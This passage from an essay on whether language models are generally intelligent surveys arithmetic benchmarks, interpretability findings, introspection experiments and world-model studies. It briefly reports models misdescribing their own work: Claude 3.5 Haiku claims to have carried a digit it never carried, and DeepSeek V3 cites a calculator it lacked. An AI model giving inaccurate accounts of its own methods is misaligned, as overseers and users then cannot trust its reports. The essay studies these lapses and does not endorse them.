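Multiplication was harder still. In *Faith and Fate*, Dziri and colleagues (2023) found that GPT-4 multiplied two three-digit numbers correctly 59 per cent of the time. When they trained GPT-3 further on a very large set of multiplications, it did well on numbers of the same lengths as those in the training set and badly on longer ones. They concluded that such models match pieces of calculations from their training data and do not learn a general method.

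Models released in 2025 could add much longer numbers, though not reliably. Bie, Dick and colleagues (2026), in *AI-rithmetic*, gave each of several models 10,000 sums, 100 at every length from 1 digit to 100, and told it to write just the answer. By 20 digits most of the models were making a noticeable number of mistakes. Two kinds of mistake accounted for 88 per cent of the errors by Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1, 92 per cent of those by Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and 63 per cent of those by GPT-5:

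- Close carry errors: the model carries 1 from a column that adds up to 9, or fails to carry from a column that adds up to 10.
- Misalignment: the model adds the numbers as if one of them had slipped sideways, usually by one place for Gemini and three for Claude.

A 75-digit sum has about 15 of these borderline columns. In some models, the errors in these columns were roughly independent of one another. With a 5 per cent chance of error at each one, a model would get 0.95¹⁵, or about 46 per cent, of these sums right. This pattern looks much more like a series of slips than GPT-3's results did.

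Other patterns were less human. GPT-5 was more accurate when the numbers' digit count was a multiple of three, apparently because it reads digits in groups of three and otherwise has one or two left over. Some models were sometimes more accurate with longer numbers than with shorter ones.

By late 2026 the best models had improved a great deal, at least when they had room to work. Mohsenvand gave ten models 220 problems on 31 October, 20 at each length, and let most of them write up to 32,768 tokens (words or fragments of words) for each, including their reasoning. Mohsenvand mentions no calculator or other tool. This table gives the number of exact answers out of 20 on the hardest problems for six of the models:

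| Model | 100-digit sums | 300-digit sums | 1,000-digit sums | 20-digit products |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 20 | 18 | 19 | 20 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 20 | 19 | 17 | 20 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 20 | 18 | 9 | 20 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 19 | 18 | 2 | 20 |
| Mistral-Large-4 | 14 | 7 | 0 | 7 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 8 | 1 | 0 | 7 |

The first three models also got every shorter sum and product right. Few people could match them on the long sums, since even someone who gets 99.9 per cent of columns right will finish a 1,000-digit sum correctly only 37 per cent of the time. GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 had not run out of space when they made errors. Their wrong answers looked just like correct ones but had between 1 and 637 wrong digits, which suggests that the models sometimes missed a single digit and sometimes lost their place.

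An informal test in *LLM Mental Math* (sanand0, 2025) found that no model could multiply two particular nine-digit numbers in May 2025. In June 2026, GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Grok 4.3 each did it five times out of five.

Language models calculate much more accurately when they write out their working. *Efficient Numeracy in Language Models through Single-token Number Encodings* (Kreitner, Hager and colleagues, 2025) reports that GPT-5 got 97.8 per cent of multiplications right when it reasoned as much as possible and 14.2 per cent when it reasoned as little as possible. Models that reasoned at length used between 5,000 and 30,000 tokens on a single calculation. Kreitner and colleagues told the models not to use calculators, but they could not rule out that a company's system used one without showing it, so they treat these scores as upper bounds.

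A current model may therefore be unable to give a long product immediately but able to work it out correctly in writing, like most people who know long multiplication. The argument that failing at long calculations shows ignorance of the rule then has little force against such a model.

Correct answers don't prove that the model has learned the rule either. Mohsenvand proves that if each step of a calculation can depend on all the earlier steps, as it does when a language model writes out its reasoning, no finite set of tests can guarantee correct answers at every length. For any such set, it is possible to construct a system that passes every test but gets a longer sum wrong. The proof doesn't show that real models are like this. In principle the same doubt applies to people, but we accept that someone knows how to add after seeing a page or two of their homework.

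### How a model adds 36 and 59

The score on a test leaves open how a model gets its answers. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes what happened inside one of the company's models, Claude 3.5 Haiku, when it added 36 and 59 without writing out any steps. The model might have memorised an enormous table of sums, or it might have used the method that children learn at school. The researchers found neither. They looked for patterns of activity that stand for recognisable things, followed how some patterns lead to others, and found two calculations running in parallel:

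1. One path estimates the rough size of the answer.
2. The other path works out the last digit exactly. A review of *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, the longer paper on this research, mentions a pattern that becomes active when the two numbers end in 6 and 9, and that favours answers ending in 5.
3. The network combines the two results and produces 95.

If the first path puts the answer between 88 and 97, 95 is the only candidate that ends in 5. The model doesn't need to carry anything, because the estimate already includes the extra ten from 6 + 9. If the estimate were too far off, the answer would be wrong by exactly ten, at 85 or 105. The second path is a lookup table with only 100 entries, one for each pair of final digits.

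When someone asked the model how it had got 95, it described the school method, including carrying the 1. Anthropic suggests that the model learned to explain sums by imitating explanations people had written, but had to develop its own internal method for doing them. Whether this mismatch counts against general intelligence depends on whether general intelligence requires self-knowledge. The mismatch also means that asking a model is a poor way to find out how it calculates. In sanand0's test, DeepSeek V3 even referred to a "reliable computational tool" that it did not have.

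Anthropic warns that its tracing method captures only a fraction of the model's computation, even for short prompts, and that some of what it shows may be an artifact of the method.

### Rules of thumb and dials

Nikankin and colleagues, in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, studied mainly Meta's Llama models and found a less tidy method, which they call a "bag of heuristics". In Bie and colleagues' summary, a sum triggers several independent, flawed mechanisms that together favour the right answer. For 36 + 59, one mechanism might favour answers between 80 and 100, another odd answers and a third multiples of five. Only 85 and 95 satisfy all three, and a fourth mechanism could decide between them. The study covered only answers short enough for the model to produce in a single step.

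Other researchers describe something similar geometrically. *Close enough?* (Bolton, Tilaye and Day, 2026) recounts a 2024 finding by Zhou and colleagues that models represent numbers with waves of different lengths. The waves are easier to picture as dials. One dial has ten positions and shows a number's last digit, and another has 100 positions and shows its last two digits. The number 36 puts the first dial at 6 and the second at 36. Adding 59 turns both dials forward 59 places, so the first goes round several times and stops at 5, and the second stops at 95.

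A number x on a dial with n positions sits at an angle of 360° × x/n, and adding two numbers means adding their angles. Kreitner and colleagues prove that any encoding made from sines and cosines in this way lets a system add on each dial separately, without carrying between dials. In the models Zhou and colleagues studied, slow waves gave the approximate size of the answer, and fast waves gave exact details such as whether it was odd or even. Kantamneni and Tegmark found that models place numbers along a helix and that this helix is causally involved in addition.

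No equally simple trick works for multiplication. Kreitner and colleagues show that each dial of a product depends on several dials of each factor. The school method has a similar problem. The twentieth digit from the right in the product of two 20-digit numbers depends on 210 products of single digits, by the formula in *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?* (2025). A column in an addition contains only two digits and a carry.

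The mistakes of some small models are consistent with the idea that a model tracks different properties of a number separately. Bolton and colleagues had five small models answer 16,991 multiplications without showing any working. One of them, Qwen3.5-2B, got 56 per cent right, and its wrong answers were off by only 1.1 per cent on average. When it got the tens digit wrong, the digit it gave still matched the correct one in being odd or even 93 per cent of the time, against 44 per cent by chance. It seems to have tracked size, and whether the digit was odd or even, better than exact digits. But Llama and Gemma models of similar size did no better than chance on odd and even.

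There is more than one correct way to add. Estimating the size of the sum and fixing the last digit is mathematically sound, and plenty of people add 59 by adding 60 and taking away 1. So a system that adds in these ways may still understand addition, even though a strict critic might say it doesn't because it isn't following the rule.

The better criticism is that rules of thumb aren't guaranteed to work outside the range in which training shaped them. That would explain why GPT-3 could add two-digit numbers but not five-digit ones. It would also explain why writing out the steps helps so much, since it breaks a long sum into short ones that the rules of thumb can handle reliably.

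### Two children or 1,024

A definition of intelligence can depend heavily on a claim about mechanism, as an exchange on the discussion site The Motte shows. In *Is your "AI Assistant" smarter than an Orangutan?*, an engineer who writes as TequilaMockingbird defines intelligence as perceptivity combined with reactivity, the ability to take in new or changing information and change state in response. An orangutan that waits for the zookeeper to leave before forcing the lock on its enclosure shows more of both than an insect that keeps flying into a window. A pocket calculator can find the square root of 529, but people don't normally call it intelligent.

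This definition doesn't require arithmetic, and the orangutan could not do GPT-3's sums. Numbers enter the argument because of how language models represent words. A model turns each word into a vector, a list of numbers that can be pictured as a direction in space, and words with related meanings point in similar directions. TequilaMockingbird argues that whole numbers all point in much the same direction, so "Mary has 2 children" and "Mary has 1024 children" are effectively the same statement to a model. If a model cannot perceive such differences, it cannot react to them, so it doesn't meet the definition.

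Another user, self_made_human, replied that this is false. A current model computes a new vector for each word in its context, and it can compare quantities and do arithmetic. It still makes mistakes, but they are a matter of degree. TequilaMockingbird answered that the example was meant to illustrate a common kind of failure, not to show that models literally cannot tell 2 from 1,024.

That clarification makes the example much weaker. A system that sometimes confuses numbers perceives them imperfectly, and TequilaMockingbird treats perceptivity as a matter of degree. Only the literal claim would have been strong enough to disqualify a language model, and the evidence is against it. On a dial with ten positions, 4 and 1,024 fall in the same place, but on one with 10,000 positions they are about a tenth of a turn apart. When Mohsenvand tested Qwen3.5-0.8B, a very small model, it solved 55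 per cent of one set of grade-school word problems. That would be hard to do if it treated all numbers as interchangeable.

The reply's explanation for why models miscount, that their input splits numbers into chunks, is less convincing. Chunking probably explains GPT-5's better results on lengths divisible by three, but Bie and colleagues found that models that process one digit at a time tended to make more misalignment errors overall.

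TequilaMockingbird has other reasons for preferring the orangutan. A model's stored information stays fixed after training, and TequilaMockingbird rejects any definition of intelligence that leaves out acting on one's own account. Both objections would apply even to a model with perfect arithmetic.

### People, calculators and tools

People also make arithmetic errors, so perfect arithmetic is a poor requirement for general intelligence. Even ordinary arithmetic is hard to defend as a requirement. Some people lose the ability to calculate after a stroke but still talk, plan and reason well, and few would say that they are no longer generally intelligent. Hendrycks and colleagues do require basic arithmetic for a score of 100, but only at the level of an educated adult.

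The reply is weaker against a critic who treats errors as evidence, because the reason for an error matters. If a bookkeeper forgets a carry, we assume she knows the rule and would see her mistake if we pointed it out. GPT-3's record does not support the same assumption about the model.

Arithmetic errors are also weaker evidence about a model's other abilities than about a person's. Bie and colleagues note that people learn arithmetic first and build more advanced mathematics on it, so someone who can't add is unlikely to be good at proofs. But language models won medals at mathematics competitions while they were still getting long sums wrong. Bie and colleagues are more worried that models have weaknesses nobody can fully anticipate, and such weaknesses are easy to see in arithmetic. Like invented facts, they are a good reason to check a model's work, but they don't by themselves rule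 out general intelligence.

Defenders of the models also point out that calculators never get sums wrong and yet aren't intelligent. This shows that good arithmetic isn't enough for intelligence, but intelligence might still require it.

Mohsenvand's own system is a version of Qwen3.5-0.8B that learned 2,446 cases covering all four operations, while an ordinary program moves it from one column to the next. It answered all 220 problems correctly, three more than GPT-6.1 Sol, and Mohsenvand can prove that it will be right for numbers of any length, provided the surrounding program is correct. A lookup table for perfect arithmetic fits on a laptop, whereas Block's lookup table for conversation would not fit in the universe. Few people would call this system more intelligent than GPT-6.1 Sol. Mohsenvand also trained a version to hold conversations and decide for itself when to calculate. Its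 arithmetic was exact, but its reasoning over several steps got worse, and it scored 5.8 percentage points below the original model on fresh word problems.

A model can also use a calculator for arithmetic. On The Motte, self_made_human compared asking a model to calculate unaided with asking a chief executive to work out the quarterly earnings on an abacus. Turing let his human computers use a "desk machine" and added that "this is not important". Kreitner and colleagues disagree, and call both tools and long chains of reasoning "merely crutches". They object mainly to the inefficiency. A model that uses thousands of tokens on one calculation has less room for the rest of a long problem, and a model that sends every calculation to a tool cannot use the intermediate numbers in its internal processing.

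They are probably right that this will hold models back in science and engineering, but written reasoning and calculators help in different ways. A model that writes out its working is still doing the arithmetic itself, and it would be odd to say that a woman can't multiply because she needs a pencil. If the model uses a calculator, a correct answer shows that it chose the right calculation, but not that it can add.

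Bie and colleagues found that Gemini 2.5 Pro did far better when it could run short programs, but it sometimes didn't use them or miscopied the result. The conversational version of Mohsenvand's system set up the wrong calculation for about 7 per cent of word problems. Those mistakes are better evidence about intelligence than a missed carry, because choosing the right calculation means working out what the problem is about, which a calculator can't do for the model.

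## Whether general intelligence requires self-knowledge

People use "self-knowledge" for at least four different things, and a system could have one without the others. These differences matter when judging a mistake like Claude 3.5 Haiku's, which added 36 and 59 and then said it had carried a 1, though it hadn't. A critic might conclude that a system so wrong about itself can't be generally intelligent, without asking which kind of self-knowledge it lacked.

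| Kind | What it involves | Who asks for it |
|---|---|---|
| Knowing what one knows | Being more confident of right answers than of wrong ones | Burnell and colleagues, as part of metacognition; Hendrycks and colleagues, who give marks for recalling facts without inventing any |
| Knowing how one reached an answer | Giving a true account of one's own method | Goertzel and Pennachin, if this is what they mean by "self-understanding" |
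| Having a lasting self | Remaining the same subject of thought over time | Pennachin and Goertzel, on a natural reading of "its own thoughts, worries, feelings" |
| Being conscious | Having experiences, such as pleasure at finishing a sonnet | Jefferson; Pennachin and Goertzel, if a program must really feel its feelings |

Legg and Hutter's formula, ARC Prize's definition and OpenAI's Charter mention none of the four, and Gubrud said that AGI as he defined it need not be conscious. A system might still need some self-knowledge to meet these definitions. For example, an office worker who can't tell her good work from her bad work won't outperform many colleagues.

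### Turing on machines that think about themselves

Turing listed things that people said no machine would ever do, including being "the subject of its own thought". He replied that this claim makes sense only if a machine has thoughts about something. When a machine is solving the equation x² − 40x − 11 = 0, the people working with it would naturally call the equation its subject matter. A machine can be its own subject matter in the same sense, because it can help to write its own programs, predict how a change in its structure would affect it, and adjust its programs after observing the results of its behaviour.

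A language model that fixed a bug in its own harness would fit this description. But an engineer could fix the same bug using the same information, so Turing's reply doesn't show whether a machine can know itself in a way that outsiders can't.

Jefferson wanted a machine to write a sonnet and also "know that it had written it". Turing thought that objections of this sort were often disguised forms of the argument from consciousness. He said that this argument, taken to the extreme, leads to solipsism, because the only way to be sure that a machine thinks would be to be the machine. But knowing that one wrote something doesn't obviously require consciousness, and researchers have now tested a version of this ability.

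Daily Nous notes that Chen and colleagues also respond to the objection that language models lack a sense of self. Someone could extend their claim that intelligence does not require autonomy, and say that it does not require a sense of self either. But Will Conner complains that they hadn't argued for the original claim, and his complaint would apply to the extended one too.

### Knowing what one knows

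A well-calibrated speaker who claims to be 80 per cent sure is right 80 per cent of the time. But a system can be well calibrated and still give its users no idea which answers to trust. Suppose two systems each answer 100 questions and get 50 right. The first claims to be 50 per cent sure every time. The second is 90 per cent sure of 50 answers, of which 45 are right, and 10 per cent sure of the rest, of which 5 are right. Both are perfectly calibrated, but only the second separates the answers that are probably right from those that are probably wrong.

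*Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, a 2022 paper by Saurav Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic, reports that large models were well calibrated on multiple-choice questions in a suitable format. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026), also from Anthropic, says researchers have since identified circuits that help models distinguish things they know about from things they don't. It adds that models still sometimes claim knowledge they lack or deny knowledge they have.

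Chen and colleagues compare models' hallucinations to people's false memories and say they are becoming rarer. Elisa Freschi objected at Daily Nous to the word "hallucination", because the model simply picks the wrong statistical correlate. Melanie Mitchell writes in *Jagged Intelligence*, published in The Yale Review, that models lack a sense of when to be confident. The same system may summarise real books accurately and write equally authoritative summaries of books that don't exist.

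Mitchell's example is the more serious problem for the models. People misremember books they have read, but they can usually tell when they have never heard of one. Still, a model that confidently invents an answer may have had some sign that it didn't know. Suppose a test gives one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or a blank. A model that is 20 per cent sure gains 0.2 points on average by guessing, so training on such scores teaches it to guess. If the test took away a point for each wrong answer, guessing would lose 0.6 points on average, and the model would do better to admit that it didn't know.

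A system's confidence can match its accuracy without introspection. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, point out that people sometimes judge their own memory by shallow cues, such as how familiar something seems. Similarly, a system could be suitably unsure about the population of a tiny village just by recognising that almost everyone finds that kind of question hard. For many purposes, it doesn't matter how a system recognises its limits. A doctor can refer cases that are beyond her to a specialist whether she identifies them by introspection or by the type of case.

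### Explaining and predicting one's own answers

People are often wrong about why they did something. In 1977, Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described a study in which shoppers compared four identical pairs of stockings and tended to prefer the pair on the far right. The shoppers attributed their choices to the quality of the stockings, and none mentioned position. Their explanations were plausible but wrong, like Haiku's account of its addition.

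If people are generally intelligent, general intelligence can't require being able to explain all of one's choices accurately. A weaker requirement would be some capacity for introspection, which means knowing one's internal states through access to them rather than by inferring them from public information.

In *Looking Inward*, Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) tested for introspection by asking whether a model can predict its own behaviour better than another model can. In a typical question, the model saw a prompt, such as a list of animals to continue, and had to predict the second character of the answer it would give, without writing out any reasoning. At first the models did about as well as they would have by always guessing the most common answer, so Binder and colleagues trained them on 30,000 examples of their own behaviour. GPT-4o's accuracy on new sets of prompts rose from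 32.6 to 49.4 per cent.

They then trained GPT-4o to predict Llama 70B's behaviour, using the same number and mix of examples that Llama had learned from. Llama still predicted its own behaviour better, by 17 percentage points. In another experiment, they changed a model's behaviour with further training, and its predictions about itself shifted to match, although that training included no examples of self-prediction.

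The model may do this by working out its answer internally and then picking out the second character, much as people find the last digit of a phone number by running through it from the start. Singh and colleagues accept that this would give a model access that outsiders lack, but don't think it would show that the model represents its own internal states. The models also could not predict features of long outputs, such as stories, and the training did not help with related tasks, such as coordinating with copies of themselves.

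Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025) object in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* that Llama and GPT-4o differ in too many ways for a fair comparison. They tested 21 open models, including some near-twins that differed only in the random numbers used at the start of training. For each pair of sentences, one grammatical and one not, they measured the probability the model gave each sentence and asked the model which was better English. If a model can introspect, its answers should match its own probabilities more closely than they match a near-twin's.

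The answers did not, and even within a single model, their correlation with the probabilities never exceeded 0.25. Song and colleagues got the same result when they asked models to choose the better next word, even in nonsense texts with no correct continuation for the models to agree on.

This comparison is much stricter than Binder and colleagues', but a low correlation is not necessarily a failure. People who call a sentence ungrammatical are not estimating how likely they would be to say it. The largest models judged grammar more accurately when answering questions than when Song and colleagues compared probabilities, so their answers may have drawn on different and better knowledge. The two sets of results are also compatible, because Binder and colleagues trained their models to predict their own behavior and Song and colleagues did not.

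### Injected thoughts

Lindsey tried a more direct method, which was to change a model's internal activity and ask whether it noticed.

1. Record the activity just before the model answers "Tell me about bread", and subtract its average activity for other words. What remains is a pattern that stands for bread.
2. Tell the model that researchers may inject a thought into its network, and ask whether it detects one and what the thought is about.
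3. In some trials, add the bread pattern to one layer of the network. In others, add nothing.
4. Count a success only if the model reports an injected thought before mentioning bread, and then names it correctly.

The order matters in the last step because a model that has already written "bread" could infer the injection from its own text. With 50 random words and the best choice of layer and strength, Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded in about 20 per cent of trials. In one failed trial, with "ocean", the model denied detecting anything and added that the ocean remained calm. It gave no false alarms in 100 trials without an injection, and the injections did not make it answer "yes" to unrelated questions whose answer was "no".

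Lindsey sets four conditions for a model's report about its internal state to count as introspective awareness. The report must be accurate, it must depend on that state, the model must not have inferred it from reading its own output, and the model must register the state as its own before putting it into words. The last condition is hard to test. If someone stimulates a model so that it tends to write "love" and then asks what it is thinking about, it might begin "I am thinking about" and end with "love" without having recognised anything. Asking whether there is an unexpected thought makes this less likely, but Lindsey admits that the experiments don't directly demonstrate that the model meets the fourth condition.

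Another of Lindsey's experiments comes close to what Jefferson asked for. Lindsey inserted the word "bread" into the model's side of a conversation, where it made no sense, and the model then called it an accident. But when Lindsey also added the pattern that represents "bread" to the model's internal activity before that word, the model called the word intentional. The text was the same in both cases, so the model must have used its earlier internal activity to judge whether it had meant to write the word. This is a limited form of knowing what one has written, and adding the pattern was enough to make the model's judgment wrong.

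Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, repeated the main experiment on two large open models with 821 concepts. The first two rows give the results for the most successful layer, leaving out garbled and irrelevant answers:

| Result | Qwen3-235B | Llama 3.1 405B |
|---|---|---|
| Reported an injected thought | 53.9% | 31.7% |
| Named the right concept | 13.9% | 12.9% |
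| False alarms without an injection | 0 of 30 | 0 of 50 |
| Wrong guesses that were "apple" | 74.8% | 21.3% |

The wrong guesses tended to be common, concrete and pleasant things, and had no apparent connection to what the researchers had injected. Lederman and Mahowald conclude that the models detect that something is unusual and then guess what it is. They compare this with Nisbett and Wilson's view that people may notice that something has happened in their minds and then make up an account of what it was. Some of the models' "yes" answers are weak evidence even of detection, because with one setting Qwen also reported feeling as though it had hands in 29 per cent of trials.

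*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) traces detection of the injection to two stages inside Google's Gemma 3 27B. Early features respond to the injection and suppress later features that would otherwise make the model answer "no". The version of Gemma trained only to predict text reported an injection about 40 per cent of the time, whether or not there was one. Across successive versions of another model, OLMo, the ability emerged when developers trained it on pairs of better and worse answers.

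Training can also hide the ability. When researchers removed the internal direction behind Gemma's refusals, the model's detection rate rose from 10.8 to 63.8 per cent, while false alarms rose from 0 to 7.3 per cent. *Latent Introspection* (2026) reports that a detection signal in three open models weakens in the final layers, so a model may detect more than its answers show.

Singh and colleagues doubt that any of this amounts to introspection. They added trials in which the prompt told the model that it was obsessed with some concept, but they left its internal activity unchanged. Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3 32B often reported an injected thought even then. When the models could choose between a manipulated prompt, a manipulated thought and neither, they could not reliably tell the two manipulations apart. They may therefore be detecting only that something is unusual. A simple program could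 accurately print "my activations were altered" whenever some internal number passed a threshold, without monitoring itself in any richer sense.

The result weakens the evidence that the models can introspect, but it doesn't prove that they can't, as Singh and colleagues acknowledge. A person can notice an intrusive thought without knowing whether an advertisement or an electrode put it there. Lindsey also warns that injection is an unnatural situation for a model. Detecting an injection is also very different from knowing how the model added 36 and 59.

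### Is there anyone to introspect?

The philosopher Daria Zakharova, in *Missing the Subject*, argues that language models can't introspect, however well they report their internal states, because introspection takes time and needs a subject who lasts through it. Each step of a conversation with a chatbot is processed separately, possibly in a different data centre, and only the text connects the steps. Derek Parfit thought a person persists through overlapping connections of memory, belief and desire with the right kind of cause, and Zakharova doesn't think rereading a transcript is the right kind of cause. She compares a chatbot's remarks about its feelings to a fictional character's diary, which may read like introspection even though the character doesn't exist.

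In Lindsey's bread experiment, changing the model's earlier activity changed its later answer even though the text stayed the same. So within one conversation, the text is not the only link between the model's earlier activity and its later answer. Zakharova could reply that in ordinary use nobody tampers with the model, and any computer with a copy of it could reconstruct the earlier activity from the text. That seems right, but it is less clear why this would make it the wrong kind of link.

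Zakharova also has an argument for readers who think a subject could exist for only a moment. People can be wrong about whether they are hungry or bored, but nobody feels hunger in the usual way and wonders whose hunger it is. Many philosophers think introspection always has this immunity to mistakes about whose state it is. She finds no such immunity in an experiment by Iulia Comsa and Murray Shanahan, who asked a model to estimate its temperature, a setting that controls how randomly it chooses words. The model based its estimate on the style of its earlier text. It could have estimated another model's temperature in the same way, so it had no special access to its own setting.

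This is a good criticism of the temperature experiment, but it applies less directly to injected thoughts, because an injection leaves nothing in the text for an outsider to read. As a control, though, Lederman and Mahowald injected a concept into Qwen and asked it whether *another* model had received an injected thought. At many layers Qwen answered "yes" as often as when they asked about Qwen itself, which is close to the mistake Zakharova has in mind. At other layers it answered "yes" more often about itself.

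Her last argument is that self-monitoring is too common to count as introspection. A laptop that slows down when it overheats monitors its own state and acts on it, and nobody thinks it introspects.

### What intelligent people can do without

All three of Zakharova's arguments concern introspection, and whether general intelligence requires it is a separate question. This can be tested by asking whether people who lack some kind of self-knowledge are still clearly intelligent. Nisbett and Wilson's shoppers were no less intelligent for misjudging their own reasons, so general intelligence does not require knowing how one reached an answer. Introspection would still be very useful in a machine. Binder and colleagues hope that people could ask a model about its beliefs and goals instead of painstakingly analysing its internal workings, though Lindsey notes that introspection might also help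 a model to deceive.

Whether intelligence requires a lasting self is harder to test this way, since even someone with severe amnesia keeps the beliefs and character she had before. But suppose a woman came into existence at noon with an adult's knowledge, spent the afternoon solving unfamiliar problems and vanished at six. She would have been intelligent that afternoon, even though she could not have kept a promise for a year or finished a long project. Those limits are reasons to want memory and stable aims in a machine, but a critic can ask for these without requiring a lasting self.

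Mitchell thinks the self matters for a different reason. In her view, a body, a sense of self and concern for the consequences of one's actions help make human understanding what it is, and language models make strange errors because they lack these things. This explanation would lose support if models without a self stopped making those errors.

We can learn little from human cases about whether intelligence requires consciousness, because the people we call intelligent are also conscious. None of the experiments helps answer this question either, and Lindsey explicitly leaves subjective experience aside. Anyone who makes consciousness part of the definition of intelligence needs a separate way to find out whether a model is conscious before saying whether it is intelligent. Turing accepted that consciousness is mysterious but didn't think we had to solve the mystery before deciding whether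 machines can think.

Knowing what one knows is the most plausible requirement of the four. People can lack much of this knowledge. David Duffy's list of neurological deficits includes "blindness without insight", in which patients can't see but don't realise it, though they are wrong about only one ability. A system whose confidence had no connection with its accuracy would never know when to check a sum, look something up or abandon a failing plan, and it would be hard to credit it with much practical reasoning. Models that reason in writing and change course when an approach fails already have some self-knowledge of this kind. The invented book summaries suggest that they have less of it than most people do. But to disqualify them, a critic would have to say how much is enough and show that people who are plainly intelligent have that much.

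## What experiments show about internal structure

A model's good answers can be a poor guide to how it works, and so can its own explanations. In The Yale Review, Melanie Mitchell describes a network that was very accurate at telling malignant skin lesions from harmless ones. It relied partly on rulers, which appeared more often in the photographs of malignant lesions. Critics who think intelligence requires a certain internal structure have proposed two main candidates.

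### Symbols and world models

One candidate for this internal structure is a set of symbols that a system can recombine by rule. Anyone who understands "the dog chased the cat" also understands "the cat chased the dog", because they have separate concepts of dogs, cats and chasing, and a rule for combining them. A system that has only learned which words tend to occur together might interpret the first sentence correctly but get the second wrong.

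The other candidate is a world model. Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI, said in 2023 that a network trained to predict text is "learning a world model". Mitchell thinks any world models these systems have "are not like ours". They may mean different things by the term, since *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) reports that people use it for video generators, learned simulators and several other kinds of program.

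Chen and colleagues set the lowest standard, the ability to predict what would happen in different circumstances. A language model shows this ability when it says that a houseplant would wilt in a dark cupboard but recover if moved back to the window in time. But the standard concerns only answers, so even Block's lookup table would meet it.

*Why We Need World Models for AGI* (2026) asks for more, namely a part of the system that works out what an action will do:

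next state = f(current state, action)

The action has its own place in the formula because seeing something happen is different from making it happen. A falling barometer is a sign of a coming storm, but pushing the needle down doesn't cause one. In the usual notation, P(storm | needle low) is high, but P(storm | do(needle low)) is not. The paper argues that language models learn only the first kind of probability because they train on a fixed record of what people wrote.

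That makes the difference harder to learn, but not impossible, because people have written a great deal about the results of their actions. The paper also concedes that a system built around the formula can still learn misleading correlations if it only observes without acting. So the formula describes what critics want a model to have learned, but experiments are needed to determine whether a model has learned it.

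### Probes and interventions

Researchers usually look for such structure in four steps.

1. They run the model on many inputs for which they know some fact, such as whether a square on a game board is empty, and record the model's internal activity.
2. They train a small separate program, called a probe, to work out the fact from that activity.
3. They test the probe on new inputs. If it is accurate, the activity contains information about the fact.
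4. They alter the activity until the probe gives a different reading, then let the model carry on. If the model's output changes to match, the model was using that information.

Without the last step, a probe may find information that the model does not use. A powerful probe may even compute the fact itself from other information in the model's activity.

### A board that nobody described

In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) used this method on a small language model they had trained on the board game Othello. Two players take turns placing discs on an eight-by-eight board, and each move must trap at least one of the opponent's discs, which then changes colour, so whether a move is legal depends on all the moves before it. The training data consisted of 20 million games of random legal moves, written as lists of squares such as D6 and C4, and included no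 rules or pictures of the board.

The model's preferred next move was illegal 93 per cent of the time before training and 0.01 per cent of the time after. To check whether it had memorised games, the researchers trained another copy without any games that began with C5, one of the four possible openings. That copy's preferred move was illegal 0.02 per cent of the time in games it had never seen.

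A flexible probe reading the board from the network's activity got only 1.7 per cent of squares wrong at the best layer, while the same kind of probe got about 26 per cent wrong on an untrained network. Li and colleagues then changed the internal representation of one square in each of 1,000 positions. The network's list of legal moves had an average of 2.68 errors before the change and 0.12 after it, both measured against the altered board. In another 1,000 positions, the errors fell from 2.59 to 0.06. These positions could never occur in a real game, so the network cannot have copied its answers from games it had seen.

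A simpler, linear probe had failed on more than 20 per cent of squares. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023) studied the same network and found that a linear probe works if it is trained to distinguish the discs of the player about to move from the opponent's, because the network represents discs this way and not as black or white. A probe can therefore miss a feature that is present if researchers describe it in the wrong terms.

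These experiments are the first strong evidence that a network can build a representation of a situation just by learning to predict sequences. They refute the claim that such training can produce only surface statistics. They show less about whether the network represents the rules that turn one board into the next, as the formula requires.

### Manhattan with impossible streets

In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (2024), Vafa, Chen and colleagues trained networks on directions for taxi journeys in Manhattan. Each example gave a start, a destination and a list of compass directions. The map has 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. A network trained on shortest routes found the true shortest route between new pairs of places 97 per cent of the time, and a probe of its internal state could identify the current intersection with 91 per cent accuracy.

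Despite this apparent evidence of an internal map, the network scored only 0.10 out of 1 on a harder test. If two routes lead to the same corner and have the same destination, the same continuations should be legal after both. The network often treated a turn as legal after one route but not after the other.

Checking one move at a time can miss this kind of failure. In a version of Connect Four with 1,000 rows, for example, the only illegal move would be to drop a disc into a full column. A program that chose columns at random, without any information about the board, would still make a legal move in more than 99 per cent of positions.

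The researchers also drew the map implied by the routes of a network trained on random journeys. Some streets on this map ran in physically impossible directions or passed over other streets. Occasional errors could not explain these streets, because a map drawn from correct routes with random errors added at the same rate looked much more like Manhattan.

Then they forced the networks to take detours, by sometimes replacing the chosen direction with another legal one. The table shows the percentage of routes that were still valid:

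| Network trained on | No detours | 1% of moves | 10% of moves | 50% of moves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest routes | 99 | 69 | 8 | 0 |
| Random journeys | 99 | 99 | 100 | 97 |

The shortest routes in the training data had about 40 steps on average. If each step has a 1 per cent chance of a detour, about a third of 40-step routes will include at least one. Since nearly a third of the routes failed, a single detour was probably enough to make most of the affected routes fail.

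The second row is harder to interpret. The network with the absurd map reached its destination 97 per cent of the time even when half its moves were replaced. It scored 0.50 on the test with two routes to the same corner, and almost perfectly on a companion test of telling different corners apart. An incoherent map can evidently still be very useful. Most people's mental maps of their own city also contain mistakes, though probably less extreme ones.

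Vafa and colleagues found the same contrast in Othello. The network trained on random games passed their tests and handled forced moves, but one trained on tournament games failed at both. In both cases, networks learned more structure from random data that covered every kind of situation than from the purposeful choices of skilled people. This is a reason for caution about language models, because most human writing is also purposeful, though it covers far more kinds of situation than taxi routes do.

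### Kepler without Newton

Johannes Kepler accurately described the planets' orbits as ellipses. Isaac Newton later explained these orbits by a force between two masses, m₁ and m₂, that is proportional to m₁m₂/r², where r is the distance between them. Newton's law also applies to problems that Kepler's ellipses do not cover.

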